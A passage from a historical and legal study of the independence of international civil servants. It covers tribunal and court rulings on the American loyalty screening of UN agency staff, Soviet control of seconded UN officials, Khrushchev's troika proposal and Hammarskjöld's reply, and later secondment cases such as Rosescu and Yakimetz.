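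Peter Duberg, an American whose fixed-term contract ran until the end of 1954, did not return the questionnaire. In 1954 he also refused to answer written questions from the American loyalty board or to attend its hearings in Paris. That July, Evans announced that he would offer new contracts to fixed-term staff whose services UNESCO needed and who met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. In August he told Duberg he would not receive one. Evans thought that refusing to cooperate with the board was inconsistent with the integrity UNESCO required.

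Duberg complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears complaints from UNESCO's staff. He had a harder case than the permanent staff in New York, because Evans had let his fixed-term contract expire rather than dismissing him. But the tribunal ruled for him in April 1955, and for two colleagues, Leff and Wilcox, on the same day. A fourth complainant, Bernstein, won that October.

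The tribunal accepted that a Director-General has discretion over renewals but held that he must use it for the organization's purposes. Evans had given his reason, so the tribunal could examine it. The tribunal found that integrity, in UNESCO's rules, concerned an official's conduct as an international official rather than loyalty to a particular state. It also found that an official who declined to discuss that loyalty with his government had not shown a lack of integrity.

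The tribunal then considered what would happen if Evans were right. Any of UNESCO's roughly seventy member governments could accuse one of its nationals of disloyalty and open an inquiry. The Director-General would have to assist each time and withdraw his confidence from anyone who resisted. International officials would then be insecure in matters of conscience, and their work would suffer.

Under the rule that emerged, an executive head may not help carry out the policy of one member government. Doing so breaches the duty of independence that binds every international official and misuses authority he holds only for the organization's purposes.

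The Duberg ruling partly made up for the lack of any penalty in Article 100(2) of the Charter, because the tribunal could annul what Evans had done for the United States even though it could not punish the United States itself. Home governments often need the organization's help to put pressure on an official, and the ruling made that help unlawful. Governments could still ask questions, send information or act against an official at home. An executive head could presumably still dismiss someone for spying if he had established the facts himself.

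UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the four judgements before the International Court. It argued that the tribunal could hear only complaints that a contract or staff rule had been broken, and that a person whose contract had run out had no right to a new one. In October 1956 the Court held, by ten votes to three, that the tribunal had jurisdiction. The complainants had enough of a legal basis to be heard because organizations often treated fixed-term staff as entitled to be considered for further employment, and Evans's announcement had set the terms on which he would consider them.

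The Court did not review the tribunal's reasoning about executive heads, so the rule has the authority of a respected staff tribunal but not of the International Court. The procedure also favoured UNESCO, which could ask for this review when the four officials could not. The Court held no oral hearing because only UNESCO would have had the right to appear.

### David Ozonoff's application to the World Health Organization

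After 1956 an executive head who refused to renew an American's contract because of a loyalty finding could expect to lose before a staff tribunal. The programme still continued for another thirty years, mainly because the tribunals protected employees but not applicants. The International Labour Organization's tribunal also hears complaints against the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), but applicants rejected by either could not complain to it. They had to sue their own government in an American court.

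David Ozonoff, a doctor and an expert in health planning, first went through loyalty clearance in 1970, when the WHO wanted him for six months to write a monograph. The FBI conducted a full background investigation, the State Department made inquiries overseas, and the government cleared him after several months. When he later applied again, the WHO would not proceed until he submitted to a new investigation, so he sued. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit described the agreement behind this requirement, which the WHO had maintained with the United States since 1953 and apparently with no other country. Under the reasoning in *Duberg*, it is hard to see how a Director-General could justify such an agreement.

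The government argued that Ozonoff had suffered no injury, since the board would probably clear him again. Judge Stephen Breyer replied that the injury occurred before the board made any decision, because a person who wanted a WHO job would avoid the activities the order listed as suspect, including some that the Constitution protects. Ozonoff said he had held back from joining organizations and expressing opinions for this reason.

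Breyer concentrated on two items in the list, "treason or sedition or advocacy thereof" and advocacy of "revolution or force or violence" to change the form of government. Under the First Amendment, the government may punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The Supreme Court had applied similar limits to conditions on employment, and it required any rule that might deter speech to be precise. The order met neither requirement. "Revolution" could include a peaceful but drastic constitutional amendment. One dictionary's definition of sedition included speaking against an established government, so "advocacy of sedition" might cover merely urging others to criticize their government.

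The first of the government's three replies was that the president has greater powers in foreign affairs. Breyer accepted this in general but gave it little weight here, because Ozonoff would work for an international organization that fought disease, and he would not represent the United States. The government had a weaker interest in his loyalty than in that of a defence plant worker, and the Supreme Court had already limited loyalty rules for such workers.

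The second reply was that the order only listed factors the board might consider, and that the WHO could ignore the board's advice. Matthews had emphasized that freedom in 1953. Breyer found no evidence that organizations routinely ignored the board's findings, and he thought a reasonable applicant would expect an adverse finding to keep him from getting the job.

The government also suggested that judges could uphold the order by reading it narrowly, but Breyer found no natural reading of "advocacy" or "sedition" that would make it constitutional.

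He affirmed the lower court's judgement for Ozonoff but limited the decision to applicants for WHO jobs. The government remained free to screen candidates for other organizations, at least outside the First Circuit's territory in New England and Puerto Rico, and continued to do so.

### William Hinton's fourth clearance

William Hinton was a Pennsylvania farmer with an agriculture degree from Cornell who had written several books on China. In 1980 the FAO hired him for six months as a consultant on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. He asked for a loyalty clearance and received it. The FAO wanted him again in 1981 and 1982, and he received clearances for both years.

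In 1983 the FAO told Hinton that it was considering him again, and he applied for a fourth clearance but received no answer. Ralph Nicolosi, an FAO official, wrote to him that it could not make final arrangements without the report. The FAO did not hire him that year, and he returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government. His case shows how badly the programme could serve its own purpose, because the United States questioned a citizen's loyalty and its delay led him to work for a Communist state instead of an international organization.

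Hinton sued early in 1984, when he expected another offer. The judge met the lawyers on 28 March, and the clearance arrived eight days later. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania put the delay at some twenty months. An application made in 1983 could have waited no more than about fifteen months, so either the court's figure is too high or Hinton had applied earlier. Nobody established the reason for the delay. Hinton blamed his political writing, and the government disputed this.

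The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Hinton now had what he wanted. Judge Troutman refused. Hinton had lost the 1983 consultancy, and his fourth clearance had been long delayed even though the first three came quickly. An employer expecting another such delay might choose someone else.

The staff tribunals had not dealt with this form of pressure. The American government never found against Hinton, so the FAO had no adverse finding to accept or reject. Delay alone could block an appointment, because the FAO would not hire an American until the process had finished. The government had argued that its reports were only advice and that organizations could hire whom they liked. Troutman noted that this freedom was of little use to a candidate if the organization always waited for the advice.

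#### The First Amendment

Troutman agreed with Breyer about advocacy, but he also reviewed the rest of the order and found no part of it enforceable as written. He considered some provisions too vague, because a reasonable person would have to guess what they covered, and others overbroad, because they covered lawful conduct as well as conduct the government might properly regulate.

The order's central terms were its vaguest. Investigators searched for "derogatory information" in order to decide whether there was a reasonable doubt about "loyalty", but the order defined neither term. The board "may" consider the listed activities, and the government admitted that the list was incomplete. Troutman compared this to a law against "bad acts" that left officials to decide afterwards what a bad act was.

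The clauses on association were overbroad because they were not limited to people who supported a group's unlawful aims. Troutman feared that the clause on serving another government's interests could apply to a diplomat who had lost a policy argument inside the State Department, particularly if relations with the country later changed and a young investigator read the file without knowing the circumstances. He even objected to the clause on sabotage and espionage because it did not require a criminal conviction. That objection goes rather far, since a government may have good reason to keep a suspected spy out of a sensitive post before it can convict him.

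His criticism of the programme's scope is stronger. The programme applied to every American in every participating organization, whatever their duties and wherever they worked. The government had not tried to identify the posts that mattered to its security. It argued instead that all Americans on international staffs were "de facto" representatives of the United States. It also argued that an organization assembling a balanced team might wrongly assume that a disloyal American on it represented American interests.

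This argument contradicted the UN Charter, under which officials do not represent their countries. Troutman, however, objected on constitutional grounds. He concluded that the government was using "loyalty" to mean political orthodoxy and wanted to keep people whose views it disliked out of international jobs.

#### Fair procedure

The order also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures. Troutman called the order's hearing rights "a sham at the outset" because the board could send allegations to the organization before the person had heard of them.

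The order did not require anyone to check that the information was accurate. Someone the board cleared might never learn how far the investigation had gone or whether it had found anything. Hinton's final clearance stated only that there was "no adverse recommendation to transmit". Troutman held that the government had denied him due process even though it had cleared him.

Four weeks before the ruling, the Office of Personnel Management had proposed clearer wording for the regulations implementing the order. Troutman thought this might help a little but could not fix the order itself. On 8 April 1986 he declared the whole order invalid and forbade its enforcement.

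#### The question of presidential power

Hinton and Ozonoff had both made a more basic argument, that the president has no power to regulate Americans' employment by international organizations. The trial judge in Ozonoff's case had agreed. Neither the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit nor Troutman decided the question, because the First Amendment was enough to resolve each case.

The omission matters because the decisions condemned a badly drafted programme but did not establish that a home government is barred from screening its nationals. Troutman conceded that the United States had an important interest in keeping spies off international staffs, and he told the government that any new programme would have to be narrower and better explained. Breyer's comparison with defence plants also suggests that work more closely connected to national security than medicine could justify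 more screening. A new order would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge if it covered only sensitive posts, defined its terms and gave candidates a hearing before the government sent anything to their employer.

Ozonoff and Hinton won protection through their rights as Americans, and neither judge based his decision on Article 100 of the Charter. A national of a country without an enforceable right to free speech therefore could not have obtained the same protection from his own courts.

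### The order since 1986

The government appealed the Hinton ruling and then moved to drop the appeal, according to Roy's *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (1986). The injunction therefore stood. It prohibits the United States from advising any third party, including an international organization, about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen".

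No president seems to have revoked Executive Order 10422. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Orders Disposition Tables*, the official record of what became of each order, list the four amendments to it but no revocation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board* (2013) still set out the board's rules on its officers, hearings and grounds for decision, as Part 1501 of Title 5. The eCFR's *Title 5* (2026), from the government's continuously updated online code, still had a chapter for the board in June 2026.

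Budget documents give some idea of whether the programme still operated. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salaries and Expenses* account in the proposed 2011 budget still provided for payments to the personnel office and the FBI for expenses under the order. This is weak evidence of actual screening, because agencies often copy such wording from one year to the next. The provision is absent from the 2022 proposal, in the Office of Personnel Management's *Detailed Budget Estimates by Agency*, and from the 2027 proposal, which appears alongside the Office of Personnel Management's *Postal Service Health Benefits Program Implementation Fund* (2026).

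There is no good evidence that the board has screened anyone since 1986. The injunction does not appear to stop the government from vetting its own employees before lending them to an international organization, because they need security checks for their jobs at home.

The injunction may be vulnerable. Hinton sued only for himself, and he died in 2004. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. An administration that wanted to revive the programme could ask a court to lift or narrow the Hinton injunction. It would not need to write a new order or formally set up a new board, but it would still have to answer the constitutional objections, and the First Circuit's decision would remain binding on the federal trial courts beneath it.

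### Remedies for staff and candidates

The staff tribunals worked fairly quickly. The Americans with permanent contracts at the UN received judgements within a year of losing their jobs, although the dispute over payment took more than another year. Duberg won less than four months after his contract ended, then waited eighteen months for the International Court to uphold the tribunal's competence. The winners received compensation, but because the Secretary-General could refuse to reinstate the 11 in New York, Lie's dismissals achieved their purpose.

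Candidates waited far longer. Ozonoff gave the court a sworn statement in 1979 and won on appeal in 1984, thirty-one years after Truman signed the order. Hinton's case took about two years and ended without damages for the lost consultancy.

The programme probably affected mainly candidates. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania cited testimony to a congressional committee that only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds by 1963. The witness added that "in many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason". The UN could reject these candidates without telling them about the information it had received, so many would never have known they had a case to bring.

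## Soviet secondment and the dispute over neutral officials, 1945–1985

The American loyalty programme dealt mainly with whether a person should get or keep a job at the United Nations. The Soviet government went further by choosing which of its nationals would work there, lending them for a few years and directing them while they were on the staff.

Until the mid-1950s the Soviet government sent few of its citizens to work at the UN, because it regarded the organization as pro-American and feared that those who became international officials would defect. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recognized in 1955 that decolonization would bring in many new members and change the organization's character, and he began to demand more posts. By 1984 the UN and its agencies employed 773 Soviet nationals, including 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna,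 59 at UNESCO and 51 at the World Health Organization.

These figures come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), the fullest description of how the system worked. American intelligence agencies wrote the study for the committee and seldom gave their sources.

### From selection in Moscow to the next nominee

The Soviet government chose which of its citizens would work for the UN; individuals did not apply. The Foreign Ministry kept a pool of employees who specialized in international organizations, and it took nominations from other ministries, some of which came to regard particular UN jobs as their own. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, investigated each candidate, and the Communist Party's Central Committee had to approve the choice. Nominations for Under-Secretary-General, the most senior post, went to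 the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. Family connections also helped. In 1983, three children of high-level Foreign Ministry officials were working in the secretariat in New York.

The UN then hired the person on a fixed-term contract as a seconded government employee. Before he started work, he reported to the Soviet mission to the UN. The mission gave him instructions, reviewed his UN work and evaluated his performance for the authorities at home, with comments from a party secretary and a KGB security officer. He had to report every contact with a foreigner, even a meeting that his UN job required. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Soviet staff avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's restaurants because being seen would oblige them to file a report. *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR* (Geran 1984), a paper for the conservative Heritage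 Foundation, noted that all but the highest-ranking staff had to live in a Soviet compound in the Riverdale section of the Bronx.

Each official also wrote an annual report for his own government, estimating how valuable his UN post was to it. The Foreign Ministry used these reports to decide which posts to keep and which to seek. At the end of his term, the official went back to a ministry, and he might later take another international post.

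The government then nominated a successor. A 1980 General Assembly resolution supported this practice by letting a country that supplied staff on fixed terms replace a departing national with another. It also affirmed that no post was "the exclusive preserve of any Member State", but Geran found that in practice Soviet nationals held some posts almost permanently. A Soviet had always headed the department for political and Security Council affairs, under a 1946 understanding among the five great powers. The UN also seems to have agreed to recruit its Russian translators and interpreters only from the Soviet Union, although it normally chose language staff through open examinations.

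Dismissal was the UN's main sanction against an official who broke his oath of independence. It would have hurt the official, but the sanction was weakened because his government could expect to choose his replacement. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the Secretary-General when the study appeared, blocked some Soviet personnel moves, but he also needed Soviet support for his diplomacy, much as Trygve Lie had needed American money.

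### The surrendered salaries

Each Soviet official handed his entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission. The clerk paid him the salary of a mission staff member of the same rank, plus 10 per cent. An official who lived outside the compound also received a housing allowance, which usually did not cover his rent. When an official left the UN, the mission took his pension contributions too.

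The agencies traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates working for international organizations were earning three times his salary and buying Western cars. The ambassador sat on the Central Committee, and his colleagues there supported him. The practice began out of jealousy but became a source of foreign currency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that it brought in about $20 million a year across the UN system, or roughly $26,000 per official. For the secretariat alone, Geran estimated that about $15.2 million of the $22.7 million that Soviet staff earned each year ended up in Moscow. Neither source explained its calculation, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

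Other member states paid about nine-tenths of these salaries through their contributions, so they were subsidizing Soviet diplomacy. More important here, the Soviet mission decided how much each official had to live on. That took away the partial financial independence from government that staff gain when an organization pays them itself.

At least three Western governments supplemented the UN pay of employees they had lent, according to *Spying at the U.N.*, a press report that described this as a much less important abuse. The supplements broke a staff rule against accepting outside pay. They also gave officials a reason to please their governments, though an official could have refused the supplement and still lived on his UN salary.

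### Evidence from outside the Senate study

The Soviet Union openly defended fixed-term contracts. In 1968 Platon Morozov, the Soviet member of a committee on reorganizing the secretariat, demanded that the UN stop issuing permanent ones. In 1975, according to Geran, another Soviet delegate, E. N. Makeev, told the Assembly's budget committee that UN staff were "not citizens of the world" and still belonged to their own countries. Given this open defense, there is little reason to doubt the basic arrangement. The more serious allegations are that the Soviet mission directed Soviet officials' daily work and that many of these officials were spies.

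The best-placed witness on the first allegation is Arkady Shevchenko. He ran the political division of the Soviet mission in New York from 1963 to 1970, then spent three years in Moscow as an adviser to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, according to Commentary's *Diplomat and Defector*. In 1973 he became the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Political and Security Council Affairs. In April 1978 he ignored an order to fly to Moscow and broke with his government. In his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*, he acknowledged that his Soviet superiors had required him to break his UN oath, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted. He had also described the surrender of salaries before the Senate study appeared.

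However, Shevchenko was not an independent witness. He had spied for the CIA for two and a half years before he defected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Book Tells How Ex-Gromyko Aide Helped Break Secret Codes*. American intelligence agencies wrote the Senate study and had presumably questioned him at length, so his account and theirs may be partly the same evidence. His conduct also complicates the American complaint, because the oath forbade him to take instructions from either Washington or Moscow, and while he worked for the CIA he was breaking it on behalf of both. Geran reported in 1984 that knowledgeable insiders doubted whether any American at the UN worked for American intelligence. They may have been right about Americans, but the CIA had recruited Shevchenko when he was one of the UN's most senior officials.

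After the break, Shevchenko told his lawyer that he wanted to keep his UN post, according to *Shevchenko row threatens to involve U.N. Secretariat*, a newspaper report from that month. He had a case on a literal reading of the UN Charter, since he was supposed to answer to the Secretary-General and not to Moscow. But the post traditionally went to a Soviet nominee. He did not keep it, and by 1984 another Soviet, Viacheslav Ustinov, was running the department. The UN's tribunal later had to decide what the organization owed to seconded officials whose governments had disowned them.

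Some of the conduct described in the Senate study took place in front of other delegations. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, the Soviet Under-Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, and non-Communist delegates complained. In 1968 Viktor Lesiovskiy, a KGB officer serving as an assistant to Secretary-General U Thant, put the United States in a poor position on the list of speakers in a debate about China's seat, and the American mission formally protested. Soviet diplomats also received advance copies of speeches that delegations had supplied for the interpreters. More seriously, the agencies thought that a document for a 1983 trade and development conference in Belgrade had grossly distorted the comparison between Soviet and Western aid.

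The estimates of espionage are much harder to assess. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted about a quarter of the Soviets in the secretariat as intelligence officers, and said that all Soviet staff there had to respond to KGB requests for help. Geran cited an FBI estimate of more than a third, apparently for the 200 to 250 Soviet professional staff in New York. The estimates may differ because they cover different groups, but neither the committee nor the FBI published a method that an outsider could check.

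Individual cases are better evidence that spying took place, though they cannot establish how common it was. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Bastion in Manhattan* mentions several arrests of Soviet mission and secretariat staff for espionage in the late 1970s. The Senate study describes Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer who worked as a UN librarian. In 1973 he met a civilian employee of the American military at a librarians' conference on Long Island. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year, and then Andreyev offered money for classified ones. A UN post suited this work because secretariat staff were exempt from the restrictions on Soviet diplomats' travel within the United States.

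The harm also depended on how far Soviet aims differed from the organization's. At the IAEA, the agencies accused the Soviets of trying to acquire Western technology but acknowledged that Moscow and the West shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A Soviet official in Vienna might therefore follow his government's instructions and still do much of what the IAEA wanted. The Scandinavians who had stayed on their ministries' staff lists while working for the League were in a similar position. Such an arrangement is reliable only while the government and the organization agree, and the official has no protection if they stop agreeing.

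### Khrushchev's three-member executive

The Soviet Union also had an argument of principle, which Khrushchev himself made at the General Assembly in the autumn of 1960. He was responding to the UN's military operation in the Congo, which had just become independent of Belgium. He accused Hammarskjöld of using UN troops to support the colonialists against the elected Congolese government that had asked for them. On 23 September, according to the record of the General Assembly's *869th meeting* (1960), he proposed abolishing the post of Secretary-General and giving its powers to three people, representing the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral states. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

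Khrushchev gave his reasons more fully on 3 October, at the UN General Assembly's *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He argued that replacing Hammarskjöld with a better man would not help, because nobody could be impartial among three groups of states with different interests. He said that there had never been any saints on earth, and that capitalists, communists and neutrals had different codes of ethics, so "each of us has his own idea of conscience". He added that if disarmament led to an international armed force, as several governments had suggested, the fate of millions might depend on the conscience of the one man who commanded it.

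Khrushchev accepted that this reasoning applied to his own side. He said the Western powers would understandably have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, so they could hardly expect the Soviet Union to trust their candidate. This was his best point, because it did not depend on showing that Hammarskjöld had acted in bad faith. An honest official may still see a dispute as people from his part of the world usually do.

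Hammarskjöld, however, came from Sweden, which Khrushchev had listed among the neutral capitalist states in his September speech. Khrushchev still called him a representative of the Western powers, so he did not think that coming from a neutral country made an official neutral. By that reasoning, it is hard to see how the third member of his proposed executive could have been neutral either. The plan makes more sense as a way of giving each group its own representative than as a way of finding someone fair.

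Critics objected that three such representatives would paralyse the UN. Khrushchev replied that they would have to reach decisions that served all three groups, and that one-sided decisions were unrealistic because no group could impose them any longer. This is a reasonable argument for requiring agreement before the UN decides to act, and the Charter already gave the great powers a veto in the Security Council for that purpose. The three-member executive would have added another veto while the UN was carrying out its members' decisions, so a state that had lost the vote or changed its mind could have stopped the work.

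Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, agreed at the same meeting that the UN's structure had favoured Europe and the Americas from the start and had become more unbalanced as Asian and African countries joined. But he argued that a divided executive could not make the rapid decisions that an operation like the one in the Congo needed, and that amending the Charter would start new quarrels. He preferred to adapt the organization within its existing rules.

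Hammarskjöld refused to resign. "It is very easy to resign; it is not so easy to stay on," he told the Assembly, and he said he would remain for as long as the smaller nations wanted him. Khrushchev kept pressing his troika proposal. In 1961 he told President Kennedy in Vienna that it was "not negotiable", and Soviet delegates made similar demands in talks on Laos and on a nuclear test ban. Few neutral states were persuaded, according to Time's *The Three Horses*, and the UN kept a single Secretary-General.

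### Hammarskjöld's answer at Oxford

Hammarskjöld gave his considered reply in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He began with an article in which the American columnist Walter Lippmann reported Khrushchev as saying in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld was not certain that the article represented Soviet policy accurately, but he had noticed the same attitude among non-communists. If that view was correct, he thought, the experiment with an international staff begun in 1919 rested on a mistake.

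In his answer, Hammarskjöld separated two meanings of neutrality. Some critics wanted international officials to avoid taking any position on a political question. He thought the Charter ruled this out, because it gave the Secretary-General political tasks that he could not drop whenever a member disliked how he carried them out. The Charter did require neutrality in the sense that officials had to do their work free from the influence of any national or group interest.

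Hammarskjöld held that a neutral official could have sympathies, antipathies and ideals, provided that he was fully aware of them and checked that they did not influence his actions. Every judge, he observed, has the same obligation. If respect for law and truth brought the official into conflict with a government, Hammarskjöld regarded the conflict as a sign of neutrality, not a failure of it.

Hammarskjöld thought a Secretary-General with vague instructions should rely on more than conscience. He should look first to the Charter, earlier resolutions and accepted principles of law, consult the national delegations in private, and report back to the political bodies as fully as he could. For the Congo operation and an earlier one in Egypt, Hammarskjöld had also set up advisory committees of governments with differing views. These methods left less to personal judgement, but he admitted that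 enough remained to bring accusations of bias.

The Congo was a hard case for Hammarskjöld's theory. The Security Council's basic instruction to him, a single paragraph, was to help the Congolese government, which then split into rival authorities, each with its own foreign supporters. The Council could not agree on which to recognize, so almost anything he did would have helped one side. Khrushchev's objection therefore has some force against a Secretary-General with wide discretion, but much less against a statistician or a translator, whose work leaves little room for political judgement and whose errors a colleague can find.

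The comparison with judges is helpful, but judges' neutrality depends on more than their character. Many countries give judges secure tenure and protect their pay because they do not rely on self-discipline alone. The Soviet officials in New York had neither protection. Their government set their pay and decided their next job, so even an official with the integrity Hammarskjöld described would have risked both by acting on it. Khrushchev's government made neutrality so difficult for Soviet officials that it was easier for him to argue that officials could not be neutral.

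Hammarskjöld shared the Preparatory Commission's doubts about officials on loan from their governments. He still wanted a reasonable number of them, particularly for tasks that needed diplomatic or technical experience, and said they had done valuable work. He objected to a secretariat in which more than about a third of the staff were short-term. He did not explain why he set the limit there, and the figure seems to have been a rough judgement. He also opposed a wider proposal, which by then had some Western supporters, to replace the international staff with national officials assigned by their governments.

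### The case for lending officials

Newer member states had their own reasons to want more fixed-term posts. Americans and Western Europeans had held more than their share of secretariat jobs from the beginning, and those with permanent contracts could stay for decades. In 1957, after 20 new members had joined, the Assembly recommended giving preference to candidates from under-represented countries and making more fixed-term appointments. Some governments were also unwilling to release officials for long periods, an understandable position for a newly independent state with few trained administrators.

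*Cancellation of Certain Fixed-Term Appointments* (1961), an internal UN memorandum from the month of the Oxford lecture, explained how fixed-term contracts could help free up posts. The UN could end one early without any of the grounds that the staff regulations normally required, provided it paid the official for the rest of the term. In the cases the memorandum discussed, the payment would be eighteen months' salary, twice what the UN would owe for ending a permanent appointment. The memorandum advised that the wish to spread senior posts among a larger membership was a sufficient answer to any charge of arbitrariness. A government waiting for a senior post would have welcomed this flexibility, but it left the official with no real protection against removal except the payment.

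David Kay, then a graduate student at Columbia University, defended the practice in *Secondment in the United Nations Secretariat* (1966). He wanted officials who would later make policy in their own governments to work together on shared problems. On this view, an official's return home is one of the main benefits of secondment, because he takes his experience and contacts with him. Kay emphasized that his proposals did not resemble the three-member executive, in which each member could have blocked the UN's decisions.

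Kay also pointed out that the UN recruited most of its short-term staff from universities, research organizations and private companies rather than from governments. This weakens part of the case for secondment, because an organization can often get fresh expertise without borrowing civil servants. An economist on three years' leave from a university, for example, brings up-to-date skills, but no ministry controls her next job.

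Permanent appointments had also never been as common as their defenders implied. Kay noted that by 1938 only about half of the League's professional officials had permanent contracts. His main evidence came from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which also used temporary officials. From 1962 its rules let them stay for two years, extendable once by a year, after which they had to leave or go through the process of becoming permanent. But the Community then had six members, all Western democracies with broadly similar aims. An official lent by one of them was much less likely than a Soviet official in New York to receive an order that conflicted with his work.

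The complaint about Western dominance was the strongest part of the case, and Nehru's speech showed that it was not only a Soviet one. But the Soviet government used it selectively. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Moscow sometimes kept its staff numbers below its share to strengthen its claim to the posts it wanted. Hammarskjöld maintained that the Charter's rule on geographical recruitment was never meant to give ideologies or governments their own representatives on the staff. The rule concerned where officials came from, and the UN could have met it by offering more career contracts to Asians and Africans, who would then have had the same security as their Western colleagues if their governments put pressure on them.

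## Limits placed on secondment, 1964–1999

A government that seconds an employee to an international organization expects a say in whether the employee stays there. Between 1964 and 1990, the staff tribunals decided when an executive head could give weight to that government's wishes, mainly by ruling on what counted as secondment.

Their definition came from a dispute in which no government took part. Higgins, a United Nations official, was on loan to the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the UN's shipping agency, for a term ending on 30 June 1964. In June 1963 the agency's Secretary-General ended the loan, about thirteen months early, without warning Higgins or hearing his side. The agency argued that it had no contract with Higgins because it had never sent him a letter of appointment. In its view, either organization could change the loan, alone or by agreement with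 the other.

The UN's administrative tribunal rejected this. According to the United Nations (1964) summary, the tribunal held that a secondment has three parties: the lending employer, the borrowing employer and the employee. The employee must consent to the length and terms of the secondment, and to any later change in them. The secondment had expired by the time of the judgement, so Higgins received compensation instead of his post.

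The tribunal added that a seconded employee keeps his rights to promotion and retirement benefits with his original employer, as well as the right to return. This definition later helped officials whose governments claimed to have lent them. Such an official could argue that he had not been seconded if his government had no job for him to return to or if he had never seen the terms.

Ten years later the tribunal applied the definition to a government's wishes in *Levcik*, a challenge to the refusal to renew a fixed-term contract. The United Nations dates the judgement to 11 October 1974. The tribunal held that the competent authorities must define a secondment in writing, including its conditions and especially its length. The Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account when such a secondment exists, but otherwise he "cannot legally invoke a decision of a Government"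 to justify his actions on a staff member's employment. The tribunal based this on Article 100 of the UN Charter.

### Rosescu and the Romanian refusal

Rosescu, a Romanian, worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. His second contract, for two years, ran until January 1979. In June 1978 the agency asked the Romanian authorities to agree to a five-year extension. They refused and gave no reason. The agency then extended his contract by only eight months, and he complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also heard cases from the IAEA.

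The IAEA's Director-General had discretion over renewals, so the tribunal could intervene only if he had misused it. The tribunal defined misuse of power as acting within one's authority but for purposes foreign to it. The United Nations' *Annuaire juridique* (1980), a yearbook of legal decisions, summarizes how the tribunal applied this test. The agency had asked for five more years, which showed that keeping Rosescu was in its own interest. Only Romania's answer had changed since then, so the tribunal concluded that the only possible reason for dropping the plan was a wish to please the Romanian authorities. It held that an executive head may not give up a measure that would benefit his organization merely to conform to one member state's view.

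Romania's own conduct weakened its position. The tribunal found no sign that Romania had agreed to Rosescu's employment only for a limited period, and in 1976 Romania had proposed extending his contract to January 1982. The judges accepted that the refusal might have looked legitimate if Romania had said it wanted him back in its own service, but added that Rosescu would still have had to consent. He had made clear that he did not intend to go home. They awarded him $50,000 and 15,000 French francs in costs.

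*Rosescu* went further than *Levcik*. In *Levcik*, the UN's tribunal had said that the Secretary-General must take a government's decision into account when a secondment is genuine, but not how much weight to give it. The tribunal in *Rosescu* suggested that a government could not call an official home against his will even for a good reason. But it did not order the IAEA to keep him, so Romania's refusal still ended his career there, at the agency's expense.

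### Yakimetz's asylum claim

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, joined the UN in New York in 1977 on a five-year contract and moved to its programme planning office in 1981. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his appointment by a year, to 26 December 1983, in a letter stating that he was "on secondment" from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office said he intended to request a further extension for him. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and on 10 February he told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from his positions in the Soviet government.

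The UN placed him on leave he had not requested and barred him from its premises, including his office and the cafeteria, although his contract had ten months left. In October he asked for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. He relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution under which staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts "shall be given every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". The UN refused him in November and again on 21 December.

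When senior officials explained the refusal to the press, they treated the Soviet position as decisive. In January 1984 the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension required Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused. Later that month the head of administration wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan goes back to his government unless it agrees otherwise. Before the tribunal, however, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar conceded that he had been legally free to give Yakimetz a career appointment. He maintained that he had considered the matter and decided against it.

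According to *Chapter V. Decisions of Administrative Tribunals of the United Nations*, a yearbook summary, the central question was whether Yakimetz had received every reasonable consideration. On 8 June 1984 the tribunal ruled that he had. It also found that he had no right to expect further employment, because renewing a secondment required the Soviet government's consent and, under the staff rules, fixed-term contracts carried no expectation of renewal or conversion. The tribunal's president, Endre Ustor, added a separate statement, and its vice-president, Kean, dissented.

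#### The vote in The Hague

Yakimetz then sought a review of the judgement by the International Court of Justice, using a procedure created after the loyalty cases of the 1950s. A committee of member states asked the Court whether the tribunal had failed to decide if there was a legal impediment to employing him further, and whether it had made an error of law relating to the UN Charter. The Court's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1990) collects the written arguments, including submissions from both the Soviet Union and the United States.

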